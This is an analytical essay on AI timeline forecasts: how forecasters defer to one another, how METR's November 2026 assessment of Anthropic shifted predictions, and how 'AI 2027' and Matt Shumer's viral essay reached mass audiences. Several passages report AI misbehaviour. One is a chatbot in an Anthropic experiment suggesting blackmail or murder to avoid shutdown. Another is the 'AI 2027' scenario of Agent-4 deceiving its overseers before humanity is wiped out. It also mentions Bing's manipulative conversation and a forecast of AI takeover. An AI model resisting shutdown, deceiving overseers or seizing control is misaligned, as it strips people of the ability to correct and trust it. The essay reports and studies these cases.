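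In August the group relied more on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) treats the uplift minus one as doubling at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would need an uplift of 20, so the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested one doubling every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt the doubling was slower. This deference moved the simple model's date for an automated coder back by half a year, from November 2027 to May 2028.

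Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 also drew partly on other people's judgement. It combined the Anthropic surveys, a private estimate from Greenblatt, and a METR experiment that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The group discloses these sources, so readers can work out how much the value depends on Greenblatt's estimate, but not whether that estimate is right.

### One report in November

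METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

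The main measurement was an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many. METR's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

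Outsiders can inspect the curve behind the 1.9 figure, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence about what caused the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues moved the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and named METR's report as their single biggest source. They inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. One can get roughly the same number from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's share of the speed-up is

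1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same sum gives 1.32. If AI causes only half of the extra progress, it gives 1.45.

The group used several methods to turn this into a date. Its main model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated pointed to late 2027, and its employees' reports of how much faster they worked pointed to mid-2028. At least three of these methods use data from inside one company, so they are less independent than they look. But only the earliest date depends directly on METR's guess about the 80%, and the others range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

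The group relied heavily on METR both times, so the contrast with April is smaller than it first appears. But other people could check the figures in April, whereas in November they had to trust METR for a crucial part.

Other well-known forecasters revised their views in the same fortnight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Paul Christiano, who now thought AI might take over from people within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Someone who had named Cotra, Christiano and Kokotajlo in Clarke's survey would have heard alarming news from all three in November 2026, all in response to the same report.

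Even disagreements between forecasters could depend on hidden evidence. Davidson, who stayed fairly cautious about an intelligence explosion, worried that some better algorithms might appear only when companies train much larger models, which would slow progress if computing power stopped growing. He counted METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

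### What changed in the retelling

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, considering only well-specified tasks. The Associated Press story carried by Scripps News said the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra, who had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, said AI probably accounted for the large majority of the continuing speed-up. Two weeks after publication, Linch wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that METR believed AI was responsible for "almost all" of it, although METR had guessed 80% and called the guess very uncertain.

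Some readers got the finding at third hand. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, linked to METR's report but quoted Cotra to explain how much it mattered. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 was more careful. In *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), it told readers that a public curve supports the 1.9 figure, but that they would have to trust METR's reading of internal material for the 80% and 1.7 figures. Caveats can therefore be preserved through many retellings, but only if each writer chooses to keep them.

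### Was METR a good person to trust?

METR's record suggests that it does not simply repeat what Anthropic tells it, and so that the whole chain is more than the company's opinion of itself. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

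METR's November findings also went further than Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

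METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration either, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. People who report something they didn't expect are less likely to be copying others' views. Some earlier evidence also came from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and traced them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the claim that progress had sped up, but does not show that AI was doing the research.

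Mowshowitz was impatient with the episode. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their internal evidence pointed to short timelines, and he didn't see why anyone needed METR to confirm it. One answer is that people at AI companies have several reasons to expect fast progress, and only some of them are evidence.

### Why people inside AI companies expect fast progress

The views held at AI companies partly reflect who joins and who stays. Suppose one in five qualified researchers expects AGI within five years, and those researchers are four times as likely as the rest to take a job at an AI company. Half the new recruits will then expect AGI within five years. If 10% of that half leave each year, compared with 25% of the other half, people who expect AGI within five years will make up 63% of the remaining recruits after three years, even if nobody has learned anything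 or changed their mind.

People who work at these companies also have real evidence that outsiders lack, because they use models months before release and see the test scores. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the recent jump as a single step, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. One Anthropic researcher told METR that AI made it worthwhile to try more ideas, some of which used to take a day or two just to program and run. Others reported handing an AI agent as many as ten ideas at once. It would be silly to ignore this evidence just because the people who have it also own shares in the company.

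People interpret their own experience in light of what they already believe. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier research showing that people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. They may also do work that AI helps with less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code Anthropic produces, which had grown eightfold since 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the newer code was as good as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagreed, which is weak evidence that staff there don't face strong pressure to agree.

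Conformity is harder to observe because people rarely admit to it. AI companies reward taking AGI seriously. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. An employee who privately thinks AGI is thirty years away can still do good work there, but may prefer not to say so. Universities have exerted the opposite pressure, as the section on funding described.

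These explanations lead to different predictions. If selection explains the beliefs, new employees should already expect fast progress on their first day. If private evidence explains them, opinions should change when a new model arrives, starting with the teams that test it. If employees are conforming, their anonymous answers should be more doubtful than their public ones, and people who leave should drift towards the views of their new colleagues. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still expects AGI soon. He has since moved his forecast both earlier and later, mostly for reasons he has published. But he left for a community that shares many of his views, so his case doesn't rule out conformity.

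Outsiders should give company researchers' predictions only a little weight, because people who expect rapid AI progress like to work at these companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people do must count slightly in its favour. Suppose the chance of finding respected insiders who predict it is 95% if it is coming by then and 80% if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% should then move to 54%.

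In their ethnographic study *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argued that the field's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student who reads the forums might get career advice from people who share their concerns, win an essay prize and take a job in safety research. The student's work then helps persuade the next group of students. As members of the field move into companies, universities and government, they take the shared ideas with them.

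This is a fair description of how the field recruits, but it doesn't show whether the field's forecasts are wrong. Physics also has introductory courses, prizes and senior people who decide whom to hire. But physicists can usually settle an argument with an experiment, while AGI forecasters may wait decades for an answer. The field also criticizes itself a lot. For example, Clarke's survey came from inside the field, at Kokotajlo's suggestion.

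### From forecast to race

Believing that AGI is close can change what people at a company think they should do about rivals. Suppose a company leads by six months and considers pausing for six months to work on safety. If AGI is three years away, the company could lose its whole lead when it matters most. If AGI is thirty years away, the lead will probably pass between companies several times anyway, so the pause matters little. A short timeline therefore makes a company more reluctant to pause alone, even though it also makes the safety work more urgent.

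Developers have used this argument for over a decade. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, which argues that companies focused on safety should be among the leaders. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Each founder could sincerely believe that the technology was safer in their hands, but each new company also gave the existing ones another rival.

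In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. This promise works only if the company is willing to call a rival careful. Brinsa recounts that by September 2026 Dario Amodei was warning that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and urging the whole industry to slow down. A company would find this more attractive than pausing alone, because it wouldn't fall behind its rivals.

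Competition between developers also makes it harder for outsiders not to defer to others' judgment. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence to stop other developers from learning from it, so as competition increases, outsiders have to rely more on the few people allowed to see such evidence.

### Effective accelerationism

Some people who expect AI to become extremely powerful think it would be a mistake to slow it down. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. Its name is a play on effective altruism, the movement that had funded much AI safety work. Its best-known advocate called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a company to build AI hardware. Supporters argued that civilisation flourishes by using more energy and creating more intelligence, and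 that attempts to control AI would concentrate power in a few hands.

The idea was easy to pass on because supporters could add "e/acc" to their names online. Several prominent technology investors did so, including Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, arguing that AI could save lives and that anyone who slowed it would be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. He called this "a form of murder". He listed existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas he opposed, and put Beff Jezos first on his list of "patron saints".

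Andreessen shared the premise that AI would be enormously powerful, but his manifesto gave no date for AGI and said little about how people would control it. Its argument about saving lives also assumes that faster development would not cause more deaths than it prevented. Safety researchers dispute this, so readers who already worried about losing control of AI had little reason to change sides. The manifesto probably had more effect on people who already disliked regulation, by giving them a moral reason for their view.

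E/acc never had a membership, so nobody can say precisely how much it grew or shrank. Its name became less prominent after 2024, while the US government adopted some of what its supporters wanted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and that July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Business lobbying and fear of China would explain these decisions even if e/acc had no influence. By late 2026 some developers, including Amodei, were asking for a slowdown because of the faster progress that e/acc supporters had hoped for.

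### Showing where an estimate came from

Forecasters have proposed several ways to make deference less misleading. The simplest, suggested by Clarke, is for people who give a date to say whom they got it from. "I defer to Cotra because she has thought about it most" is more useful than "2040", because a listener who has already heard from Cotra knows not to count her view twice.

People can also publish the estimate they would give if they ignored everyone else's. Suppose Alice thinks AGI is 4 years away, while Bob and Carol each think it is 12 years away. Bob and Carol respect Alice, so they move halfway towards her and both say 8. The average of the three public answers is 6.7 years, but the average of their independent views is 9.3. Alice's opinion has made up two thirds of the public average instead of one third. For this reason, one forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum usually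 states probabilities close to their independent view. The forecaster admits that deference is hard to separate out, because those views come from talking to a wide range of people.

The AI Futures Project publishes its model online, where anyone can change the assumptions. Someone who thinks Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them can enter a lower number and see how far the forecast date moves. The project also gives each author's forecast separately. In August these ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, a disagreement that a single team forecast would have hidden.

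People can also defer to a published model. Cotra explained the assumptions behind the 2020 model at length, and by 2022 some of Clarke's respondents were naming it as a source. It was the most detailed forecast available, so even people who had not examined its assumptions could repeat its estimate as a credible one.

None of this helps when a company has redacted the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report. Forecasters would benefit more if a second team got the same access as METR and wrote down its conclusions before comparing them with METR's.

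## How a forecast reaches a mass audience

Most people hear about rapid AI development from a video, a podcast or a post that a friend sent them, not from reading METR's assessment of Anthropic or trying the AI Futures Project's model. Two documents reached this wider audience: "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and "Something Big Is Happening", an essay Matt Shumer posted on X in February 2026.

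### The route of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a story, told in dated sections, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI agents take over the company's research, Chinese spies steal one of them, and the United States and China race to develop AI. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it. The story has two endings. In the one where the committee keeps using Agent-4, AI eventually wipes out humanity.

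*AI 2027* came from writers who already had a reputation. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a similar story in which he anticipated chatbots and American limits on chip exports to China. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander opened *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, with the earlier story's record, including misses such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander had joined the project as a part-time volunteer, and he told readers he hoped his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo.

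In the first few weeks the website had almost a million visitors, and 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Kokotajlo also talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast. Ross Douthat, a *Times* columnist, interviewed him in May 2025. Later that month Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the interview.

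The scenario reached its largest known audience through a video adaptation. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released the video in July 2025 and announced it to its newsletter's 500,000 subscribers. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports 8.9 million by December, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that the count had passed 10 million by March 2026. The average view covered 29% of the video, or roughly ten minutes, so the total watch time for the 8.9 million views equaled about 2.6 million complete viewings. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

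Each audience also helped attract the next. Near the start of its video, 80,000 Hours gives people a reason to watch by telling them that politicians in Washington took notice and playing a clip in which Vance says he has read the paper.

### What got lost on the way

AI 2027 gave dates that its authors did not expect to hold, and their median dates were already later than 2027 when it launched. Alexander said they kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and partly because changing it "would be annoying". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one in five chance that things would go that fast or faster.

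The most likely year can come before the median because each possible delay is unlikely, but at least one of them will probably happen. The forecasters gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story that takes the most likely path at every step would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Events in such a story will therefore usually happen sooner than they do in reality.

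Few of these qualifications fit into a headline. Kokotajlo told Douthat that his best guess was now 2028, but the transcript appeared under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) did let Kokotajlo explain that this forecast was just one possible scenario, so people who read past the headline could learn that.

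Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave it a higher probability, even though adding an event cannot make a scenario more likely. Kokotajlo accepts this criticism. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, he says that some readers thought the team was more confident than it was, and that the chance of exactly this scenario is extremely small. He hoped other people would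 write rival scenarios, but a contest for them drew only about fifteen entries, most of them poor.

### A warning, or a reason to race?

Kokotajlo told Douthat that the scenario was "a forecast, but it's not a recommendation" and that such a future would be quite bad for humanity. Some readers nonetheless took it as a story about the danger of losing to China. When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up under Chinese AI.

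Much of the story supports this interpretation. China steals OpenBrain's technology and stays about two months behind, and this threat is the executives' main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. Kokotajlo also said in the interview that if one country put its superintelligent systems to work while the other held back, the first would dominate completely within about a year. The conclusion that racing is a mistake depends on a further premise, that the companies can't tell whether their AI is deceiving them, and a reader who accepts everything else but doesn't accept that premise has a good argument for going faster.

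The team did not always help its own case. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post, focused on the team's prediction that the United States would stay ahead. Kokotajlo says that Alexander rewrote the scenario several times to make it more engaging, though the events remained the team's best guess. One critic thought the resulting arms-race thriller had overshadowed the argument about safety.

Nobody surveyed readers before and after they read the forecast, so the number who drew this lesson is unknown. Vance's answer is weak evidence, because American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years. His answer could even count as a success for the authors, since he didn't dismiss a pause outright. Some viewers of the 80,000 Hours video complained about its focus on the United States and China, so they noticed the theme without being persuaded by it.

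The same team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), states its recommendation openly. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

### Can a scenario bring itself about?

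Some critics thought that "AI 2027" could make its own predictions more likely. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that it used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hid how much people could still change. If readers conclude that nobody can stop the AI race, fewer will try, and it becomes harder to stop.

Kokotajlo worried more about the companies. He expected them to put the scenario in presentations to investors, raise more money and go faster, and then to cite China when they cut corners on safety. He said this concern "does keep me up at night a bit". He defended publishing it by arguing that the companies were looking for reasons to do what they already wanted to do, and would have found others, while the public could not avoid a danger it hadn't heard of. He compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus was heading for a cliff and not telling the passengers, in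 case the driver accelerated.

This defence works only if the scenario has little effect on companies and a much larger effect on everyone else. This is possible because AI companies already knew the arguments and most of the public did not. But Kokotajlo offers no evidence about the size of either effect, and such evidence would be hard to get. If AI develops more slowly than in the story, the warning may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong. If it develops as quickly, the story may have helped speed it up or may simply have been right. An investor presentation that quoted the scenario would be some evidence for his fear, though the company might have raised the money anyway.

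Sun also asked whether training AI models on internet text, which includes stories about AI taking over, might lead them to behave that way. Kokotajlo thought that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but that a system that would turn on people because of one was too fragile to trust in any case.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a start-up that makes an AI writing assistant, and invests in other AI companies. He posted his essay on X on 10 February 2026, according to Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) says he had wanted to explain AI to his parents over Super Bowl weekend and found nothing both accurate and easy for them to follow. He thought Dario Amodei's essays required too much technical knowledge.

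Shumer opens the essay by comparing the present to the weeks before the pandemic, and warns of something much bigger than Covid. He writes that AI now does the technical part of his job, and that he describes an app, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He warns that lawyers, accountants and doctors will have the same experience. He advises readers to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children about careers. At the end he asks them to share the essay with someone they care about.

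The Covid comparison reminds people how it felt to ignore an early warning, but Shumer chose a warning that turned out to be right. People also bought emergency supplies before the year 2000 because they feared that computers would fail, and most of those supplies went unused. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón adds that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas companies have to buy AI, make it comply with regulations and decide who is liable for its mistakes. So the comparison works better for how fast AI improves than for how fast it replaces workers.

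*Fortune* printed a shorter version the next day as Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI*. It kept the personal stories but left out the METR research that the original had cited. It also kept Shumer's stronger version of a prediction by Amodei, who had said in May 2025 that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Shumer wrote that it *will*, and added that many people in the industry thought even this was conservative.

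### Testimony and data

The most thorough criticism came from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *The AI panic ignores something important*, Olson (2026) found no hard evidence in the essay's 4,783 words that AI would soon put millions of office workers out of work, and called it "more testimony than evidence". She cited a survey of more than a thousand executives in which many had cut jobs in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Researchers at Yale had found no clear disruption of the labour market since ChatGPT's release.

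Olson was right about the missing evidence on jobs, but one of her examples was already out of date. She cited a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, but Shumer was writing about models released a year later. METR's later experiment, mentioned in the previous section, found a small speed-up, which was probably an underestimate.

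Testimony from someone who uses AI all day is much stronger evidence about programming than about law or medicine. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn argues that programming is unusually easy to automate because a computer can test whether the code works. A lawyer can't test a contract this way. The article also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and noted that it gave no data to show that AI could write complex apps without errors.

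Shumer's record was another reason for caution. In 2024 he claimed that his AI model, Reflection 70B, was the best of its kind in the world, but independent researchers could not reproduce the results. He apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, as the technology writer Om Malik recounts in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* on om.co. Many readers did not know this. Nahman, a writer outside the technology industry, describes in *#256* reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest before learning of Shumer's record.

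Other critics supported AI but objected to Shumer's alarm. Chilson and Frazier (2026), also in *Fortune*, thought he should have presented AI as an opportunity, and feared that alarm would lead legislators to restrict the technology. They acknowledged that Shumer had since said he did not mean to scare anyone.

### Eighty million views

The essay had over 20 million views within 24 hours, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. By Wednesday morning it had 40 million views and 18,000 reposts, according to Ground News' *An AI founder's viral 5,000-word post*. A *New York* magazine article, reposted as QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), reported 73 million views by Thursday morning. Olson's column reported more than 80 million a week later, and the count reached 85 million by the end of the month. About 86% of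 those views therefore came in the first two days.

A view on X does not mean that anyone read the post, and one person can account for several views. Authors who look at their own posts also add to the total, according to X's *About view counts*. If the average person who came across Shumer's post saw it four times, and one in ten read it to the end, eighty million views would mean twenty million people, including two million who finished it. The true proportions are unknown, and the count also misses anyone who read the essay in *Fortune* or on Shumer's website.

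Writers often overstated the essay's reach by treating views as people, reads or downloads. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* treated 72 million views as more than a third of X's users. Pavón wrote that people had read the essay over 70 million times, and Big Questions' *Something Big Is Happening* said they had downloaded it 80 million times. Visitors to "AI 2027" may also have been counted as readers. "AI 2027" reported almost a million visitors in its first weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who make the 80,000 Hours podcast, later called it a scenario "read by millions". The number of visitors had surely grown by then, but some may not have read the long web page.

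### Why these two?

People have offered many explanations for the success of these documents, and most are guesses.

| Possible reason | "AI 2027" | Shumer's essay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete date | In the title | Only "one to five years" | Guess |
| A plot | Yes | No, a personal account | Guess |
| An insider as narrator | Former OpenAI researcher | Head of an AI start-up | Guess |
| Personal stakes | Everyone's survival | The reader's job, savings and children | Some research on sharing |
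| New AI models that week | No clear link | OpenAI coding model five days earlier | Guess |
| Opponents passing it on | Critical blogs and podcasts | Critics on X and in *Fortune* | Guess, though dates help to test it |

The best research on why people share articles looks at emotion and usefulness. In 2012 Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman published a study of almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles. Readers were more likely to email articles that caused awe, anger or anxiety or gave practical advice, and less likely to email sad ones. Shumer's essay fits these findings well because it combined anxiety with a list of things to do. However, readers emailed positive articles more than negative ones overall, which counts against Chilson and Frazier's simple claim that messages of fear spread quickly. The findings may also not apply to X, which selects posts to show to strangers, because the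 study covered articles that people emailed to particular friends in 2008.

A forecast can reach a mass audience without a date or a plot, as Shumer's essay did. Messinger thinks the story in "AI 2027" kept people watching, and experiments show that people absorbed in a story tend to adopt beliefs that fit it. But a story that holds people's attention doesn't necessarily get them to share it.

Timing probably helped Shumer. Fortune had reported on OpenAI's new coding model on 5 February, investors were selling software shares, and many people were trying out AI agents for the first time. Good timing is not essential, though. "AI 2027" reached a mass audience despite appearing the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, when most newspapers were focused on other news.

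Opponents kept Shumer's essay in the news. *Fortune* published the essay, Kahn's critique, and Chilson and Frazier's reply. But the post already had about 70 million views when Kahn's article appeared on Thursday, and Olson's came a week later, so the published rebuttals can't explain most of the audience. Critics on X may have contributed earlier, since Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes people arguing about the essay there on the first day. X also pays some users whose posts attract a large audience, which gave those users a reason to join in whatever they believed.

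A better comparison is 80,000 Hours' second video, which had the same presenter and a similar budget but was about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It got 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the "AI 2027" video, although the average viewer watched more of the Grok video. Production quality therefore can't explain the gap. The subject may, because videos about "AI 2027" by the BBC and by a smaller YouTube channel also did unusually well for their makers. But Messinger mentions only successful videos, and others about "AI 2027" may have done poorly.

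Messinger also suggests that people shared the first video more. Links from outside YouTube brought it about 356,000 views (4% of its total), compared with about 30,000 (1.1%) for the second. That difference directly accounts for only about 5% of the gap in total views between the videos. Most viewers came from within YouTube, which recommends videos to people likely to watch them. Early visitors from outside may have helped get the video recommended, but the epidemic model, in which one person tells another, describes only a small part of this audience.

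The hardest thing to explain is why similar documents did not reach a mass audience. *What 2026 Looks Like* had the same main author as "AI 2027", Kokotajlo, and the same dated format, and its forecasts proved good, yet its readers were mainly people who already followed AI closely. It appeared in 2021, however, before ChatGPT existed and before Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI. Alexander named two other scenarios that came before "AI 2027", by L Rudolf L and Josh C. Neither became comparably famous, though Kokotajlo considers L Rudolf L's a model of how to write one. CFG's *The future of AI*, from a European think tank, sets out five possible futures, from a collapse in AI funding to an intelligence explosion. Its readership is unclear, which is typical, because people usually publish audience figures when they are impressive.

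Luck may explain much of the difference. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. Some chose without seeing others' choices. The rest each belonged to one of eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the others varied widely between groups. One song that came 26th out of 48 among people choosing alone came first in one group and 40th in another. If essays spread in a similar way, some that hardly anyone noticed in February 2026 may have been as likely to succeed as Shumer's.

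## How news media, paid campaigns and politicians pass the arguments on

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the warning to the European Parliament. ControlAI, a British campaign group, seems to refer to the same statement when it writes on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts think AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This claim is stronger than the original statement, because people can give two dangers the same priority without thinking them equally likely.

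Journalists, campaigners and politicians choose which claims to pass on and what to emphasise. They also lend claims their own authority and make them familiar by repeating them. Von der Leyen gave the statement the authority of her office but added no evidence about AI.

A journalist's choice of whom to quote can mislead readers even when every quotation is accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers expect AGI within three years, and a journalist is five times as likely to quote one of them as one of the others because their forecast makes a better story. About 36% of the forecasts that readers see will then predict AGI within three years. A journalist who preferred to quote debunkers would mislead readers in the other direction.

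Emphasis can matter just as much. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail about the same experiment that he had found deep in the company's research paper. The video then got 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

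### Four storylines about chatbots

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how chatbots attracted so much excitement between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis analysed six chatbots' websites, public statements by 17 prominent people such as Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 86 *New York Times* articles. Bareis then grouped the recurring metaphors, themes and cultural references into four storylines.

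Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. An early version of ChatGPT's landing page invited people to "Ask me anything", although the model could not look anything up and often made up facts. Some news coverage portrayed chatbots as uncanny. The journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife, and his newspaper ran several alarming headlines about it.

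A third storyline was a battle between technology giants. Bareis found that the newspaper used this metaphor more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told Roose that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. In the last storyline, AI would bring apocalypse or salvation. Bareis thinks excitement peaked with the open letters of 2023 about pausing AI and preventing extinction, and that these letters drew attention away from present problems such as misinformation and the power of a few companies.

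The study is useful for showing where a theme came from, but not how common it was. Searches of the newspaper's archive returned more than 800 results, including duplicates, and Bareis kept the articles that dealt most directly with what chatbots could do. This selection probably excluded calm articles about other aspects of AI. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible promotion, so calling the coverage hype assumes that its claims were implausible.

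In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined 31 texts by technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as mixed. They then looked for shared assumptions about human nature, who controls AI, the economy and time.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues find that people who disagree about almost everything else agree that it is urgent to act on AI. Enthusiasts want to speed it up, catastrophists want to stop it, and critics want immediate action on the harm that AI companies already do. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this urgency leaves less room for democratic choice, because voters and parliaments can only react to a technology that seems to be developing by itself. They also object to talk of what AI will do to "humanity",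 because it hides that some groups will lose much more than others.

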